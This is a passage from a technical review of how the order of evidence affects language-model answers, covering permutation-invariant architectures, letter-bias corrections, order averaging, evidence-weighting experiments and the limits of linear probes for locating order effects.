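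Conductance credits the position that holds the information at a given layer, wherever that information came from. The output depends only on the last token's final state, so at the final layer the last position must receive all the credit, even if it holds mostly information from the first word. Much of the growing recency therefore reflects information moving to the position that produces the answer, so it doesn't establish that models give late evidence more and more weight. In a prompt with a question after the evidence, that position is in the question rather than the evidence.

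The last token's state in an early layer is a poor place to look for the belief value, because much of the information that will determine the answer is still at other positions. If an order effect arises as that information moves to the last token, it would count as a readout-level effect. By the final layer, all the information has arrived, but almost no readout is left to examine. A cut point between these layers is more informative, particularly if the researcher varies its depth and also examines the states at the evidence tokens.

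### Can a causal model undo the order itself?

A model could avoid order effects by first sorting its input into a standard order. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies an easier task, in which the model has to restore a shuffled sequence given an exact description of the shuffle. The paper proves that a transformer with a causal mask cannot do this at any depth, because every shuffle puts at least one item later than its original position and the mask prevents information from moving back to earlier positions.

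The proof covers a simplified transformer without feed-forward networks, with a separate marker for every position and a particular input format. Two layers are enough without the mask. They are also enough with the mask if the input ends with blank "scratch" tokens, because the model can then write the sorted sequence into positions that come after all the items.

The result is narrower than its title suggests and doesn't imply that causal models must have order effects. A model can become independent of order by sorting, but also by adding up the evidence with equal weights, as happens at the last token after one layer in the three-token example. The hidden states at the evidence tokens will still depend on order, but the tokens of a question that follows can attend to all the evidence, and their states could encode the same belief value in every order.

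### Architectures that remove order

Designs that guarantee the same answer in every order have to change both the mask and the positional encoding. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that giving all items the same positions isn't enough, because the causal mask still lets later items attend to earlier ones but not the reverse. Its design therefore also blocks attention between items. The drawback is that a model may need to compare items while reading them. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) notes that, in models that choose among candidate actions, attention to earlier candidates can enrich the representation of a later one but also makes that representation depend on the order.

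PINE, a method from Wang and colleagues that needs no further training, keeps attention between documents but makes it bidirectional. Within a document, tokens still attend only to earlier tokens, which preserves word order. When computing attention from a given document, PINE places that document last and ranks the others by their attention scores, calculated without positional encoding, with the highest-scoring document nearest. Neither this procedure nor the input token vectors depend on the original document order, so by induction no later layer does either. The proof requires PINE to be applied in every layer, in every attention head and for every token.

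On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test in which models pick the better of two responses, Llama-3-70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better response came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it was right 87.6% of the time in both orders. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 8.7 points over a run with shuffled responses, but that run scored 78.9%. Random shuffling should rarely produce a score below those of both fixed orders. Compared with the average of the two fixed orders, the gain is about 3.5 points, and for the 8B model it is close to zero. In question answering over documents, PINE was 1.2 points better than ordinary inference with 10 documents and 2 points worse with 20. An earlier method, which blocks attention between the responses and gives them the same positions, is also independent of order, but with the 8B model it scored only 56.5% on the same reasoning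 test, compared with 73.4% for PINE.

Laya, a small model that reads a text with a list of options and returns a probability for each, has no causal mask, so order enters only through its rotary position encoding. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Navin Kumar R, 2026) tested it on 270 twelve-option questions, with the options in 24 orders. The released version was right in some orders and wrong in others on 31% of the questions. This figure was 11% for a version fine-tuned on shuffled options, and 0% for a third version with a parallel layout, in which every option starts at the same position and cannot attend to the other options. The third version's accuracy was within half a point of the second's.

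The accuracy of the parallel version nevertheless ranged from 88 to 95% depending on where the correct option stood, and Khan and colleagues concluded that the layout doesn't equalise accuracy across positions. Position cannot have caused this 7-point spread, because if the model gives the same answer in every order, moving the correct option doesn't change whether that answer is right. All questions shared the same 24 orders, so some positions happened to hold the correct options of easier questions more often. When *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh L, 2026) compared each question only with itself, the spread was zero.

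The standard layout scores options higher in some positions than in others, even when the options are identical. Khan and Logesh L quote a note in Laya's code reporting that the scores of five identical options spread by 3.59. If this is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, one option was about 36 times as likely as another. The effect was much smaller in their own tests, which averaged over many cases. The most probable position received 1.4 times the probability of the least probable with five identical options, and 4.9 times with twelve. The parallel layout reduced these ratios to 1.1 and 1.2.

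### Why these designs fit both explanations

If a model shows strong primacy and PINE removes it, both the representation-level and the readout-level explanations predict that result. PINE makes the belief value the same in every order, so $b(\pi)=b(\pi')$. It also removes the information about order that a biased readout depends on, so $r(\pi)=r(\pi')$. PINE's success therefore confirms that order enters through the mask and the encoding, which is already part of both explanations.

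Laya's last stage is a small network that turns one hidden state per option into a score. It has no positional encoding of its own, so all information about order must reach it through those hidden states. Even this clear separation does little to show whether the order effect arises in the representation or the readout. A state could encode an option's merit correctly and its position separately, and the last stage could then add a bonus for certain positions.

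Removing order information only from the layers before the cut point would be a sharper test. The belief value at the cut point would then be the same for every order, so any remaining order effect would have to arise after that point. If no effect remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because the later layers would receive states unlike those in training and might no longer show their usual bias.

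## How far can tests on the model's answers go?

For many of the most capable models, outside researchers see only the answers, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. As the toy models showed, answers to one question can always fit both explanations, that order changes the internal state or that it changes only how the answer is read from it. Researchers can still narrow the possibilities by assuming a simple form for the bias and checking whether it holds, removing the question to see what preference remains, or asking a different question about the same evidence. Averaging over orders is a common remedy for order effects, but it reveals the least about where they arise.

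### Subtracting a preference for a letter

If a model favours the letter A regardless of which option it labels, a researcher could measure that preference and remove it from every answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proposed such a correction, called PriDe, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, after finding large biases in the models of the time. Llama-30B, for example, scored 68.2% on a general-knowledge test when the correct option was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

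PriDe treats the probability of each letter as a product. If option $o$ stands at letter $d$ in order $\pi$, then

$$P_\pi(d)=\frac{1}{Z_\pi}\,P_{\text{prior}}(d)\,P_{\text{content}}(o)$$

where $Z_\pi$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. To find the prior, PriDe rotates the options so that each one appears once at every letter, and averages the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. The content terms then add the same amount to every letter, so any difference between the letters must come from the prior. PriDe estimates the prior on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and divides it out of the answers to the rest.

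*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example of what such a correction has to do. The researchers asked Phi-3-mini, a small model, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when "heat" stood at A. In the other three, A received 56%, 56% and 68% of the probability, and "heat" received the rest. The log-odds in favour of A were 0.24, 0.24 and 0.75 nats. Lowering A by 0.8 nats relative to the other letters would correct all three answers, and the model would still be right in the remaining rotation if A leads there by more than 0.8 nats.

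PriDe's formula is a version of the readout-level explanation. Zheng and colleagues assume that the content factor, which they describe as the model's true belief about the option, is the same in every order, and that the bias enters separately, through the letter. If they are right, the model should choose the same option in every order, except in ties, once we divide out the exact prior. This result would favour the readout-level explanation, because one fixed bias would account for every change of answer. It would not prove that explanation, since a model could include the same bias in its belief value.

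### How often answers change, and where they go

PriDe doesn't make answers agree across orders. Ok and colleagues showed this with 41 open models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks by separating two quantities that a common measure of bias combines. That measure is the standard deviation, across letters, of the share $f(r)$ of all answers that fall on letter $r$ when every question appears once in each rotation of its options.

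A question whose answer never changes cannot make these shares uneven, because the chosen option visits every letter once. Only the other questions matter. Let $F$ be the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations, and let $g(r)$ be the share of the answers to those questions that fall on letter $r$. With $K$ options,

$$f(r)=\frac{1-F}{K}+F\,g(r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{SD}(f)=F\cdot \mathrm{SD}(g)$$

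The second factor, $\mathrm{SD}(g)$, is the positional skew. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions, with those answers spread over A to D in the proportions 30, 25, 25 and 20%, would have a pooled bias of 0.014. So would a model that changes its answer on only 10% of questions, with those answers in the proportions 45, 25, 25 and 5%. The first model's flip rate is four times the second's, but its skew is only a quarter as large.

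The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also more common when the model's top two options were close. In a typical combination of model and benchmark, if one question whose answer flipped and one whose answer stayed the same were picked at random, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between its top two options 85% of the time.

The skew instead followed the model's preference for particular letters. Ok and colleagues estimated that preference on a separate 5% of the questions. On four-option tests, the median cosine similarity between the estimated preference and the skew of the changing answers was 0.87, compared with −0.10 when they shuffled the estimate's letters.

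PriDe reduced the skew by about a third but left the flip rate almost unchanged. It also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across positions of the correct option from 16.7 to 9.6 points. A fixed preference for letters therefore explains little of why the model switches answers when the order changes, though it explains much of which letters the model switches to.

The remaining flips may occur because the letter preference varies from question to question or because PriDe estimates it badly. Both would be compatible with a readout-level effect. Order may also change what the model encodes about the options. Ok and colleagues don't separate these possibilities, and they describe their results as observable effects rather than internal mechanisms. The link between flips and close decisions doesn't separate them either, because a small disturbance can reverse a close decision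 whether it arises before or after the cut point.

Two other results are evidence against each model having a fixed preference for one position. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates political science studies, presented pairs of items to a model in both orders. The model's choice changed with the order on 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. The model leaned towards the second item by 3.6 percentage points in one study and had almost no lean in the other. Repeating identical requests changed the choice only 1.4% of the time, so random variation explains few of the changes.

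The size of the position effect also depends on the prompt. When Li, Li and colleagues added five solved examples, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions for the correct option rose from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. A correction estimated with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

A high flip rate with little skew doesn't by itself show that a model is answering at random. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* attributes the many changed answers of its small models to random responding, because gains and losses in accuracy were about equal. But that balance shows only that reordering didn't systematically help or hurt. Showing that the changes were random would require repeating the same order and finding as many changed answers.

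### Hiding the question

A preference for a position is easiest to see when the model has little else to base its answer on. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the four answer options to questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges, but not the questions. He put the correct option in each position in turn and kept the other three in the same relative order.

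If the options' content has no effect on the choice, the model is right with the correct option in slot $j$ exactly as often as it chooses slot $j$. Call that rate $q_j$. The model always chooses one of the four slots, so

$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}P(\text{correct}\mid\text{correct option in slot }j)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}q_j=1$$

A model that always answers D would score 0, 0, 0 and 100% as the correct answer moves from A to D. These scores also sum to 100%, so their mean is 25% however strong the preference for a position. Any mean above 25% must come from the model's use of the content. Ovcharov used 400 questions for each placement.

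| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean accuracy | Gap between best and worst slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1% | 18.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7% | 52.8 points |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2% | 8.5 points |

Nova Pro's mean is statistically indistinguishable from chance, although it clearly chose some slots more often than others. Sonnet 4.6 chose the last slot 45% of the time and the first 8%. It was right on 65% of questions when the correct option came last and 12% when that option came first, but its sum shows that it also used the content. GPT-5.6 chose the slots almost equally often and could often pick the correct option from its wording alone.

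Testing with only one order of the answer options can make a preference for one position look like above-chance accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the questions, which seemed better than chance. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was the correct option in 29% of the questions. Its tendency to answer A would by itself have produced a score of 28.7%.

A preference for certain answer slots, without any use of content, favours the readout-level explanation. Nova Pro's choices can hardly result from giving too much weight to evidence in some positions if it made no detectable use of the evidence. A preference that the model adds to whatever it encodes about the options fits better. However, the model may instead encode an expectation that examiners tend to put the correct option in certain places, which would be part of its belief value. This could explain Sonnet's preference for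 the last slot even though the correct option came last least often in this examination, because a mistaken expectation is still a belief.

We also don't know whether the preference stays the same when the question is visible, because Ovcharov moved the correct option through the slots only with the question hidden. Repeating the test with the question shown would reveal the form of the bias. A fixed push should have the same size in log-odds in both conditions, as in Model 2 of the toy models. If the model gives more weight to evidence in certain positions, the effect should grow when the question makes the options more informative. But a bias that grows with the evidence can arise on either side of the cut point, as in Models 1 and 3.

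### Averaging over orders

Order averaging almost always improves a model's predictions, for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model gives an answer $y$ the probability $P_k(y)$ in order $k$, and we measure its error by the negative logarithm of that probability. The gain from averaging over $m$ orders is

$$\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl(-\log P_k(y)\bigr)-\Bigl(-\log\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}P_k(y)\Bigr)\;\ge\;0$$

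By Jensen's inequality, the gain is positive whenever the probabilities differ between orders and zero when they are all equal.

The three toy models show why a gain from averaging cannot identify the source of an order effect. With evidence of ±2, each model gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, which have a mean error of 0.81 nats. Averaging the two probabilities gives 50%, which has an error of 0.69 nats. The gain is 0.12 nats in all three models, wherever their order effect arises.

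Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, measured this gain on 3,059 yes-or-no items, each with 3 to 60 short passages of evidence. They ran two models on 16 permutations of every item and found average gains of 0.104 nats for Qwen2-7B and 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen's answers depended much more on order than Llama's. These gains don't show that averaging made the answers more accurate, because $y$ here was the answer the model preferred in the original order, not the correct one. The permutations moved passages only within six bands, so a passage at the beginning of a long list could not reach the end.

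Averaging can improve accuracy too. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh and Misri (2026) tested two small models on 1,200 four-option questions. They averaged the probabilities over the four rotations of the options, and also ran the smaller model with its weights rounded to four bits. The flip rate here is the share of pairs of orders for which the model chooses different options.

| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, average of four | Flip rate, one order | Flip rate, average of four |
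|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 49.4% | 54.8% | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4-bit weights | 35.1% | 47.8% | 64.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.4% | 71.2% | 27.7% | 15.3% |

In one of their examples, the 4-bit model had to choose the items that would be most useful at home during a power failure. It chose slot A in all four rotations and was right once. Its average probability over the rotations was 0.38 for "flashlights and extra batteries" and 0.24 for the next most likely option. Averaging largely cancelled the preference for A, leaving the effect of the content.

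Averaging answers across evidence orders would work whether the model holds a correct belief and order biases only the readout, or order distorts the belief itself. If the model encoded a different error in each order, and the errors pointed in different directions, they would partly cancel in the average. In that case, no single run would have encoded the better answer that the average gives.

The flips that remain after averaging are more informative. For the last column of the table, Khan, Logesh and Misri averaged over the four rotations of the original list and, separately, over those of the reversed list. Each set puts every option in every slot once, so a fixed slot preference should largely cancel in both, and would have cancelled exactly if they had averaged log-probabilities. The two averages still gave different answers on 15 to 19% of questions, even with unrounded weights.

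Some of these cases may be near-ties, but the rate suggests that a fixed slot preference isn't the whole explanation. Reversal changes which option follows which, while rotation mostly preserves it, so the effect may depend on each option's neighbours. That dependence could come from the causal mask as the model reads the options, or from a readout that compares them one after another.

Agreement between orders also doesn't mean that averaging has recovered the model's underlying answer. Ok and colleagues tested a related method, which multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these new cases, that wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice.

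### Asking a second question

If order distorts the belief value, every answer that depends on that value should change, but if it distorts only one way of answering, another way may be unaffected. *Look at the Text* (2024), an early comparison of this kind, compared the letter to which a model gave the highest probability as the first token with the option the same model named in its written reply. It concluded that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than tests of the first token alone had suggested.

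*Same Answer, Different Future* takes this approach much further. Li, Wu and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, coin tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. In the six models they could run themselves, they measured the prediction in two ways. The continuation is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. The estimate is the model's stated answer to a question, by default how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. An ideal observer would give the same prediction both ways.

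The models' continuations and estimates often didn't agree. The researchers varied the proportion of heads and measured how closely each answer followed it, where 1 means exactly and 0 means not at all. After a record of 64 tosses, Llama-3.1-8B's continuation scored 0.74 and its estimate only 0.02. When the prompt stated the probability of heads directly, the continuation scored 0.01 and the estimate 0.99. Anyone who had asked only for the estimate would have concluded that the record had no effect on the model.

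The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, Llama's estimate after the record scored 0.43, up from 0.02. Qwen3-8B's estimate scored 0.20 when it answered directly, but 0.96 after it wrote out a count of the heads. In both models, information from the record was available but was not reflected in every answer.

### Adding new evidence

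To measure how much evidence stands behind a prediction, Li, Wu and colleagues appended $m$ new tosses and observed how far the prediction moved. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the proportion in the new. They fitted

$$p_{\text{post}}=c+a\pi+S\kappa,\qquad w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $a$ measures the influence of the old evidence, and $S$ measures the influence of the new evidence. The weight $w$ is the number of new tosses the old evidence counts for.

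Consider an ideal observer with a uniform prior, 64 old tosses and 16 new ones. With 48 heads in the old record and 4 in the new, the observer predicts heads with probability $(48+4+1)/82=0.646$. If the old record has only 16 heads, the prediction is 0.256. Changing $\pi$ by 0.5 has moved the prediction by 0.390, so $a=0.780$. Changing the new tosses from 4 heads to 12 moves it by 0.098, so $S=0.195$. The weight is

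$$w=16\times\frac{0.780}{0.195}=64$$

which is the number of tosses in the record. A model with $a=0.57$ and $S=0.35$, roughly what the largest models showed, treats the same 64 tosses as if they were 26.

The researchers asked for the estimate in two ways, as the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. The table gives the weights for five of the nine models. An ideal observer would have a weight of 64 in every cell.

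| Model | Record, expected number | Summary, expected number | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

These five include the lowest and highest weights for each form among all nine models. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. Qwen3-32B gave the summary about five times as much weight as the record under one question and slightly less weight than the record under the other, so its answers don't seem to come from a single stored count.

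Li, Wu and colleagues tested their claim that models recover this weight by re-reading the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, they blocked everything after the record from attending to its first 48 tosses. This didn't change the hidden states over the last 16 tosses, which the model had computed while it could attend to the earlier ones. The record's weight still fell from 14.4 to 4.2, so those states evidently didn't carry enough of the earlier evidence to replace direct attention to the first 48 tosses.

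Counting in writing removed most of the discrepancy. Three models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-122B, reasoned in writing before answering the next-toss question. They typically wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. The resulting weights were 58 to 67. When the same models answered directly, the weights were 17 to 30 for the record and 16 to 107 for the summary. The answers followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong. In 183 cases, Qwen3.8-27B made a miscount that implied a different answer from the true count, and in 179 of them it gave the answer that matched its miscount.

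Some proprietary models weighed the evidence well. Gemini 4 Argon gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 64, usually without reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, with a short reasoning step that the researchers couldn't switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave the record 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. We can't tell from the models' replies whether the weight arises in the answer or in the computation before it.

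### Running the same test on two orders

These comparisons vary the form of the evidence, not its order, so they don't show which explanation of order effects is right. In one control experiment that does concern order, the researchers described a hundred coin flips in a sentence, with different proportions of heads in the first fifty and the last fifty. The later flips had much more influence on the continuation in all three models tested. The difference between the two slopes, which should be zero, was 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, 1.02 for Qwen3-8B and 0.66 for Gemma-3-12B. This is strong recency, but the experiment used only the continuation, so we can't tell whether the estimate also showed recency.

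The full method would be easy to apply to order. An experimenter could take a record of 64 tosses, with 24 heads in the first half and 8 in the second, and reverse it. Both versions contain 32 heads, so both should give a prediction of 0.5. The experimenter would then ask the model for the continuation and both estimates after each version. If reversing the record changes only one of these answers, the result favours the readout-level explanation, because the other two show that the information needed for a consistent answer was still available. If all three change by the same amount, a difference in a shared belief value becomes more likely, although a bias common to all three readouts would have the same effect.

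New evidence could then help show whether the difference lies in the model's beliefs or in the readout. Suppose a model with primacy predicts 0.55 when most heads come early and 0.45 when they come late. If these predictions are beliefs that the model updates as an ideal observer would, 16 new tosses should reduce the gap from 0.10 to 0.08, and 64 should reduce it to 0.05. If the readout shifts the answer by a fixed amount towards whatever came first, the gap should stay at 0.10. Recency is harder to test this way because the new tosses also move the old ones away from the end of the text. Adding a neutral passage of the same length instead, a control that Li, Wu and colleagues used in other experiments, would show how much of the change comes from that move.

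Repeating the procedure with other proportions of heads would give a weight for each order. A constant push would change only $c$, and a readout that made all predictions less extreme would shrink $a$ and $S$ equally. Neither would affect $w$, so neither of these simple readout biases could explain different weights in the two orders.

These tests would not rule out a readout that re-reads the evidence and gives more weight to the early tosses. Such a readout could change all three answers together, and new evidence would dilute its effect just as it would dilute a distorted belief. Li, Wu and colleagues' results make re-reading a serious possibility. To distinguish it from a changed belief value, we would have to examine the hidden states at the cut point.

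## Can a probe show that the model encodes what its answer misses?

The best-known evidence that a probe can show this comes from long prompts. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on two tasks in which only one item in the prompt was relevant. In one task, the prompt listed 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers, and the model had to return the identifier paired with a given key. In the other, the prompt contained 30 documents, one of which answered the question.

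The researchers put the relevant item in 11 evenly spaced positions, from first to last, and recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer for 110,000 prompts per task. They then trained a linear probe for each layer to predict the relevant item's position and tested it on unseen pairs or documents. In the key-value task, there was always a layer whose probe located the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the pair wasn't there. In the document task, the best probe was also more accurate than the model's answers at every position.

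Lu and colleagues called this "know but don't tell", meaning that the model finds the information but fails to use it in its answer. This explanation attributes position effects to the readout, because it assumes that the model's internal state contains the needed information wherever it appears in the input.

Their results by layer fit that explanation less well. The probes needed more layers to locate an item in the middle of the prompt. In further tests with 35 to 50 documents, the model also answered less accurately for positions where the probe's accuracy peaked at a later layer. If the model finds the middle document late, it has fewer layers left to extract the answer, so the problem would lie in forming the representation rather than in reporting it. The correlation doesn't establish this either, since anything that makes middle positions harder could both delay the probe's peak and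 make the model's answers less accurate.

### Location and content

The probe predicted the relevant item's position, not its content. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and being able to cite from it are distinct, though connected. The problem is worse for order effects, because the experimenter changes position, and a state that records the order is compatible with both explanations.

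The result still shows that the model matched the key in the question with one in the list, because the keys were random and the state couldn't otherwise have revealed the right pair's position. But the match may have been imprecise. The 11 positions were spread over 100 pairs, about ten pairs apart. A state that placed the target somewhere around 50 would let the probe choose correctly between 40, 50 and 60, but not between 49, 50 and 51.

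A causal experiment suggests that models do have such vague pointers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists of facts, such as who loves which food, and asked about one of them. They then replaced the last token's state with one from a run on a different list. They designed the lists so that the new answer would show whether the state pointed to a position in the list, to the item named in the question, or directly to the answer. With 20 entries, position alone controlled Gemma 2 2B's answer near the start and end of the list, but it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from entries close to the indicated position. The models also retrieved entries by their content, which partly made up for this imprecision.

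The comparison was also uneven because the probe only had to choose among 11 positions, while the model had to reproduce an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. If a model always found the right pair but copied each digit correctly 99% of the time, it would return the correct identifier in only 72% of cases. Copying errors could therefore produce a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's even if the model used the location correctly, though they wouldn't by themselves explain why accuracy depends on position.

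The probe had another advantage because it learned from thousands of prompts labelled with the correct position, and the model never received those labels. Lu and colleagues also chose the best layer after seeing the results for every layer, which favours the probe, though probably only slightly with so many prompts. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), choosing the layer using only training data changed the result by no more than 0.001.

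In an appendix to the 2024 study, Lu and colleagues came closer to measuring the content by applying the logit lens to the 30-document prompts and tracking the score of the correct answer's first token. The scores were nearly identical for different positions of the relevant document up to layer 20, where the score rose sharply if that document came last. At layer 31, later positions had higher scores, but in the final layer the last position fell from highest to lowest. Lu and colleagues conclude that the bias arises during the model's internal processing. With a cut point at layer 31, the encoded answer would show a recency effect, but with one at layer 15 it would show hardly any order effect. The similarity of the scores at layer 15 is weak evidence, however, because the logit lens is less reliable before the last layers.

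### Position probes in later models

There seems to be no full replication on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026), which moved one relevant document through ten positions among nine fixed distractors. But its main models date from 2023 and 2024. They are the transformer Pythia-2.8B and two state-space models of similar size, which carry information forward in a running summary instead of attending to earlier tokens.

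| Model | Accuracy at the start, compared with the middle | Accuracy at the end, compared with the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +5.2 points | +7.5 points |
| State-space model, version 1 | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| State-space model, version 2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

Only the transformer favoured the start, but in both kinds of model, a linear probe could classify the relevant document as near an edge or in the middle better than a probe trained on shuffled labels. Since position is decodable even without a preference for the start, its decodability cannot explain that preference. Behera and colleagues add that their probe doesn't show that the model stores or uses the content of the answer.

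Position may also matter less to how some newer models retrieve information. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method to 22 models. Among the answers they could attribute to one of the three mechanisms, retrieval by position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. It was the most common mechanism in every model that uses the same rotary encoding in every layer, and in none of the models that vary the encoding between layers. In models that vary it, an accurate position probe would be even weaker evidence of how the model reaches its answer.

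Anyone repeating the experiment would also need a task where position still affects accuracy. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions accurately wherever the relevant document appeared in the prompt. But in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of reasoning tasks placed at the end of a 64,000-token prompt and only 8% of those placed in the middle.

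### When the output matrix learns late

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a model can encode something its answer misses, though it doesn't involve order. The study followed Pythia-6.9B through its pretraining, using 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet" to check whether the model preferred "are" to "is". The cut point was the final hidden state, so the readout consisted only of the output matrix.

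After 512 of 143,000 training steps, a probe could decode from that state whether the subject was singular or plural with 93% accuracy, but the model chose the right verb only 50% of the time, which is chance. By step 2,000, both were 100% accurate. Probes that received only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers instead of hidden states, stayed near chance, so the probe's success depended on what the model had computed.

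He and colleagues also trained small models (31 million parameters) with the output matrix's learning rate set to a quarter of normal, normal, or four times normal. The slower the matrix learned, the larger the early gap between what a probe could decode about the next word's frequency and what the model's output expressed. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the two higher rates and by step 2,048 at the lowest. This is causal evidence that the readout's development affects the gap, although they did only one training run at each rate.

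The probe and the answer can disagree because the probe and the output matrix can read the same state along different directions, here $u$ and $w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}}$. A similar mismatch could produce a readout-level order effect. If reordering the evidence shifts $h$ by $\delta$, with $u\cdot\delta=0$ but $(w_{\text{are}}-w_{\text{is}})\cdot\delta\neq0$, the answer changes but the belief value doesn't. He and colleagues show that the two directions can differ, but not that reordering evidence in a finished model produces such a shift.

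Some gaps remained at the end of training, but they are harder to interpret. The table compares the finished model's choices with two probes, one on its states and one on the same network before training.

| Task | Probe, untrained network | Probe, finished model | Finished model's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb after "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Verb after "The author that admires the senators" | 73% | 100% | 75% |
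| "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" | 86% | 100% | 63% |

The probe was right 86% of the time even on an untrained network, which hasn't learned to compare numbers. The probe had probably learned for itself which number tokens stand for large values, so He and colleagues don't take the gap on this task as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

### Comparing probes with the output probabilities

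Even when a probe beats the model's written answers, the information missing from those answers may be visible in the output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3 models 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, which it did in half the cases. The smallest model answered "yes" every time. They then compared how well a probe and the log-odds of "yes" over "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

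| Model | Correct written answers | AUC, log-odds of "yes" | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model gave "yes" a higher probability for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but the probability was always above one half. Raising the threshold for "yes" above one half increased its accuracy to 81%. The 8B model's written answers scored lower than the 4B model's, partly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". In all three models, the output probabilities already contained most of the information missing from the written answers, and the probe added little.

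Lu and colleagues compared their position probe only with written answers, so they could not tell whether the model had nearly given the right answer. A study of order effects should measure the answer's log-odds for every order of the evidence. A threshold that is the same in all orders cannot change the log-odds, but it can determine whether a shift in them changes the written answer from "yes" to "no".

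Part of the probe's success also came from the conclusions alone. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises included. Some invalid conclusions evidently looked implausible on their own. A probe for the weight of evidence needs a similar check, because it may have learned to recognise a document's topic or wording instead.

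### How a probe can hide a bias

A probe for order effects has to predict the belief value, but it can be trained on different labels. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct answer and another to predict the model's own choice, and the second was usually more accurate. Both kinds of label affect whether a probe shows an order effect. The model's choice changes with order, so a probe that predicts it well will show an order effect even if it relies on the information that a biased readout uses. A probe trained on the correct answer learns to ignore the effect of order, because that answer is the same in every order.

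That second problem can make a biased state look unbiased. Take two opposing items of evidence with correct log-odds $y=x_1+x_2$. Let $z$ be $+1$ when the positive item comes first and $-1$ when the negative one does. Suppose that the model's belief value is biased towards the first item, and that the state also records the order separately:

$$h=(h_1,h_2)=(y+z,\;z)$$

The model passes $h_1$ on as its answer, so its order effect is representation-level. Now train a linear probe to predict $y$ from states in both orders. It can find the exact solution

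$$\hat y=h_1-h_2=(y+z)-z=y$$

and will report the same value in both orders. The probe has used the record of the order to correct the bias, which the model itself doesn't do. A researcher who took $\hat y$ for the model's belief would wrongly conclude that the order effect arises in the readout.

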